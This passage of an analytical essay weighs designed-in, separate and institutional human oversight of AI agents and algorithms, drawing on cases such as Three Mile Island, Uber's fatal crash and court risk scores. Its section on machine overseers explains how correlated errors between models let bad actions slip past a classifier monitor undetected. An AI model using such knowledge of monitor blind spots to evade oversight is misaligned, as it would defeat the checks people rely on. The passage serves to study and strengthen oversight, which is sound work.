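Two people can therefore both defend "designed-in" oversight and still disagree. One may want the builder to plan it before launch, while the other wants it inside the application. A company that plans a separate approval service from the start would satisfy the first person but not the second. Anticipatory oversight takes place both before and after launch, since a person sets the limits before the agent acts and revises them afterwards.

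### The argument for designing it in

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person can reduce a risk only with information about the case, time to use it and the power to change the result.
2. All three depend on how the system works: what it records, how long it holds an action and which controls it has.
3. These features are hard to change once the system is in use.
4. Whoever builds the system should therefore build the oversight too, before anyone uses it.

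The EU's AI Act takes the position that oversight should be designed into high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues take the same position on agents, warning against "governance add-ons" fitted after development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns developers the task of building the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause, and leaves deployers to choose which kinds of oversight to use.

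The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant supports the claim that oversight depends on how the system works. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that the automatic system received the water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct display of it. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Better training might have made them more suspicious, but they still would have had no direct reading of the water level.

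The ability to intervene can be just as hard to add later. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. If a payment system has no way to hold a transfer, a reviewer can only find out about the transfer after it has gone through.

Interfaces often aren't hard to change, at least for whoever owns the code. This weakens the case for designing oversight in from the start, which relies on the claim that systems are hard to change. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a three-month study in which researchers made six changes to an interface that tutors were already using for oversight. The tutors worked with the new version in the final weeks. Missing records are harder to fix, because a company that starts logging an agent's sources tomorrow still can't recover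 what the agent read last month.

Oversight that is designed in from the start can still be designed badly. The designers of Three Mile Island duplicated every safety system and expected people to do little, and the control room reflected that expectation. Even a good design may stop working as the staff change. Wu, Ziems and colleagues argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) that the tasks easiest to hand to an agent are often the ones through which junior staff learn to judge the work. If an organisation hands over those tasks, in ten years it could still have an excellent review screen but nobody able to use it well.

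### The argument for a separate safeguard

People who prefer a separate safeguard usually argue that oversight should be independent. The team that builds an agent wants people to use it, and if the team also builds the checker, both may overlook the same problems. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that an independent body, such as internal audit or a board's risk committee, check whoever configures an organisation's agents. Otherwise a company might document every manager's approval limit but leave its agents' limits to vendor defaults and individual engineers.

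A separate safeguard also suits systems whose internals the organisation can't access. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), a company that uses a commercial model through the provider's interface controls the prompt, the material it sends and the checks around each call, but not the model's weights, its training data, its updates or what the provider logs. Such a company can build oversight only around the model. It can also update a shared service like Cheng and Cheng's without changing any of the applications.

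The best argument against separate oversight is that it has less information. Darapaneni and colleagues write that external audit "adds independence and loses access", and the same applies to separate software. A service that receives only a finished score can't tell whether the model misheard the applicant. Like Cheng and Cheng's service, it also can't stop an action that never reaches it, so a separate safeguard depends on a connection inside the system it supervises.

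Moving the oversight code out of the agent's application doesn't guarantee independence. If the agent's developers run the approval service and choose its thresholds, they still control the oversight. An auditor with her own account and the authority to stop payments may be more independent, even if her stop button is inside the application. Independence requires someone who can overrule the developers and whose pay or promotion doesn't depend on keeping the agent running.

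### The argument that institutions come first

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, begins with an earlier decision, whether to use an algorithm at all. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

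Green argues that these policies let governments use algorithms on the assumption that people can oversee them, although most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people the tool would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

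Oversight that doesn't work can still reassure the public. Green concludes that such oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man after a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but other people had chosen the system.

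A court can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

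His alternative has two stages. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be out of the question however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the human role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
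|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Where people would work with an algorithm, the agency would test the two together, first in a laboratory with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. It could go ahead only if the algorithm improved their decisions and they could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has approved it.

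Darapaneni and colleagues also prioritise organisational measures over interface design. They want reviewers to know that they may override the system, to train on cases with known errors, and to face no career penalty for slowing things down. Someone should check reviewers' decisions both when they agree with the system and when they disagree. Reviewers should also have the relevant information when they decide, which is the only recommendation that is mainly about screen design.

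Institutions can fail too. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that impact assessments tend to become checklists that nobody revisits. They cite research on New York City's Local Law 144, which has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The research found that few employers had published the required summaries and that audit methods varied widely. A committee that approved an agent also can't stop a bad payment months later unless somebody has built a way to do so.

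The evidence on how well people oversee algorithms is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight by an unknown amount. His proposal also needs an interface, because an agency can't test whether officials catch errors without giving them a screen, some cases and a way to refuse the algorithm's advice. He therefore agrees with those who want oversight designed early, but would add that the agency might abandon the project if officials fail the test.

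### Overseers for show

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. The image of a loop suits a robot with a remote supervisor, who receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no such return path, so someone can be "in the loop" the way a colleague copied into an email is, with no expectation that they will act.

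Wilson and colleagues argue that the law has rewarded this vagueness. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. The *SCHUFA* judgment makes the GDPR harder to avoid with a nominal reviewer, but it helps only when somebody challenges the arrangement.

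They suggest asking whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what difference that makes, and what evidence there is. If a person in a decision process has no evident effect, they would call the claim humanwashing. New systems would struggle to meet this standard because they have no record yet, though a vendor could admit that it hasn't tested the reviewers. The phrase can stay, since Baum and Laux's definition makes it precise. But a reviewer at a gate can approve decisions without really checking them, so a buyer also needs to ask what effect the reviewer has.

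An overseer with little control may still get the blame. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology's reputation. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed it mainly to human error. An Associated Press report on the official findings mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end.

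In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver may well have been careless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost never needs help, which people are known to do badly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI products whose providers use a "human in the loop" to shift liability to users and contractors.

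Studies have mixed findings on how people assign blame between humans and AI. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites two studies of driving with conflicting results. One found less blame for the automated driver when both it and the human had made a mistake, while the other found more blame for automated drivers in every situation tested.

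Elish gives a counterexample from the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software caused massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the story broke, almost two years after the first overdose. Operators are therefore probably most at risk of blame when an accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it. An organisation can protect them a little by recording in advance who chose the system, who set the reviewers' workload and what their screens don't show.

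Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an invented lender whose agent proposes freezing accounts or sending them to debt collectors. A reviewer considers about 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds each if she works eight hours. The agent guesses from names which customers are women and treats them more harshly than men who pose the same risk. The reviewer can't see that pattern in single cases. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that her approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed, and that the lender remains accountable. No court has yet divided responsibility between a company and the person who reviews its agent.

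### Whether another machine should do the checking

If people are poor checkers, a machine might do the job better. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that an organisation decide what its oversight must achieve before it decides who should do it. It should then compare people and machines on speed, reliability, cost and precision. If machines are better on all four, they should do the checking, and if neither is, the organisation should combine them. Salgado-Criado doesn't think accountability requires a human decision-maker. When a lift falls and injures someone, the manufacturer or the maintenance company can be liable even though nobody chose to make it fall.

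Green adds another premise to the argument, although he wants a different remedy. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than officials, and then ask those same officials to check the predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, so this can leave officials with a harder job than before.

Anthropic's coding agent already uses a classifier to block dangerous commands. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March, and it was available to everyone by July. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

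The best reply is the problem of shared blind spots, which Prifti and colleagues allowed for in their failure model. To measure it, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same factual claims. Suppose that the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that r is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

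p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model would pass 10% of 1,000 bad refunds and another would pass 5%. If their errors were independent, about five refunds would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 25 would. At worst, the first model would pass every bad refund that the second passed, and 50 would get through. The models agree on the refunds that get past both, so nothing alerts a person.

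Buying the second model from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using one method to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they used another method to read the same activity. Accuracy made more difference. In the refund example, reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 still lets about 18 bad refunds through, while halving both error rates lets through about 11.

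Commercial models also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the answers may have been in their training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. These results may not hold for newer models, but using a model from another company does not guarantee an independent second opinion.

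This weakens the case for relying on a second model, but it doesn't show that a person would do better. A reviewer who performs worse than the machine on average can still be useful if she can draw on information it lacks. For example, before a large payment, she can phone the supplier and ask whether its bank details have really changed. Wu and colleagues would delegate more to agents when a qualified person can inspect the output, someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and the stakes are limited. If nobody can tell a good output from a bad one, a reviewer's approval adds little, and the organisation needs a different way to test the outputs or a different use for the system.

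People also have to choose what the machine overseer should enforce. Salgado-Criado leaves deployers to set the acceptable range for measures such as fairness between groups. A classifier can apply such a limit continuously, but its accuracy is not evidence that the limit is right.

### A bought hiring tool

Suppose a company buys software that scores recorded job interviews. The company can't inspect or change the model, and the vendor updates it twice a year.

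The argument for designing oversight in applies mainly to the vendor. The company has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can insist on transcripts, exportable logs, notice of updates and a way to process applicants without a score. Article 14(3) of the AI Act allows vendor and buyer to divide the work in this way. The company can also design oversight into its own part of the process by having recruiters record their own rating before they see the score, and by making sure that the system never rejects anyone automatically because of a score.

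After the purchase, the company can add a separate audit of the scores. A gap between the average scores of men and women would be weak evidence of bias, because the groups might differ in experience. Darapaneni and colleagues address this problem in their lending example by comparing customers at the same level of risk. In their simulated records, the agent proposed action against 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's, and the gap at equal risk was 6.0 percentage points. They had planted the bias themselves, so the result shows only that the method can detect bias. The hiring company could compare the scores of men and women whom recruiters had rated equally before seeing the scores.

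Such an audit can reveal a fault but can't repair the model. If the vendor won't fix it, the company can only stop using the tool, which makes Green's order of work particularly sensible here. Before signing, the company could give its recruiters a set of interviews, some with scores it knows to be wrong, and compare their decisions with and without the tool. If they follow the wrong scores, the company shouldn't buy the tool in the hope that an on-screen warning will help. The manager who wants faster hiring shouldn't judge the trial.

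### A payment agent built in-house

The online shop is in a better position with its refund agent because it controls the code. Before launch, it can keep the payment password away from the agent, hold large refunds and log the evidence for each one. It could add these controls later, but that would take more work because it would have to find every workflow that uses the old password. A stop button added after launch also can't recover money the agent has already sent.

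The approval service can still be separate from the agent. If the payment tool blocks any large refund that lacks the service's signed approval, oversight is also designed into the payment system. That oversight is independent only if somebody outside the agent's team sets the €450 limit and can halt payments. In a small shop, that might be the owner or an outside accountant.

Ordinary code can enforce the fixed limits, and a classifier can look for unusual requests among the small refunds. The shop should keep Eva's approval for large refunds, because a classifier with the same blind spots as the agent would pass the same bad payment. The shop also has to give her enough time to review them. If it rushes her and she approves a fraudulent refund, the investigation should start with whoever set the pace.

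### Which disagreements remain

Most of the disagreement between designed-in and separate oversight disappears in these cases, because a separate approval service works only if someone builds the payment tool to enforce its decisions. The disagreement between interfaces and institutions also shrinks, because Green's tests require a working screen, and reviewers need the authority to use it. Gaube and colleagues likewise call for the human, technical and organisational parts to be designed together. Records, holds and ways to undo an action should be in place before launch, while thresholds, staffing and screen layout can change as evidence comes in.

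People can still disagree about when oversight must be shown to work. Green would keep an algorithm out of high-stakes decisions until tests show that its oversight works, while Utah's prescription pilots let use begin behind a gate and collect the evidence there. Green's rule seems safer for irreversible harm, given how many people in experiments approved dangerous actions. For small refunds, the tests could easily cost more than the errors.

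Better oversight also doesn't address the objection that a system shouldn't exist. Many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and would object to an accurate system as much or more. That disagreement is political, so testing the human reviewers can't settle it. Green points out that effective human checks would make such a system harder to oppose.

The hardest case is a machine that has been shown to make fewer mistakes than the person who could overrule it. Salgado-Criado compares this to an old debate about whether a decision is legitimate because of who made it or because of how well it turns out. Tests can measure how many extra errors giving a person the final say would cause, but they can't determine how many of those errors a rejected applicant, or anyone else, should accept in return for having a person who can be asked to explain the decision and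 can change it.
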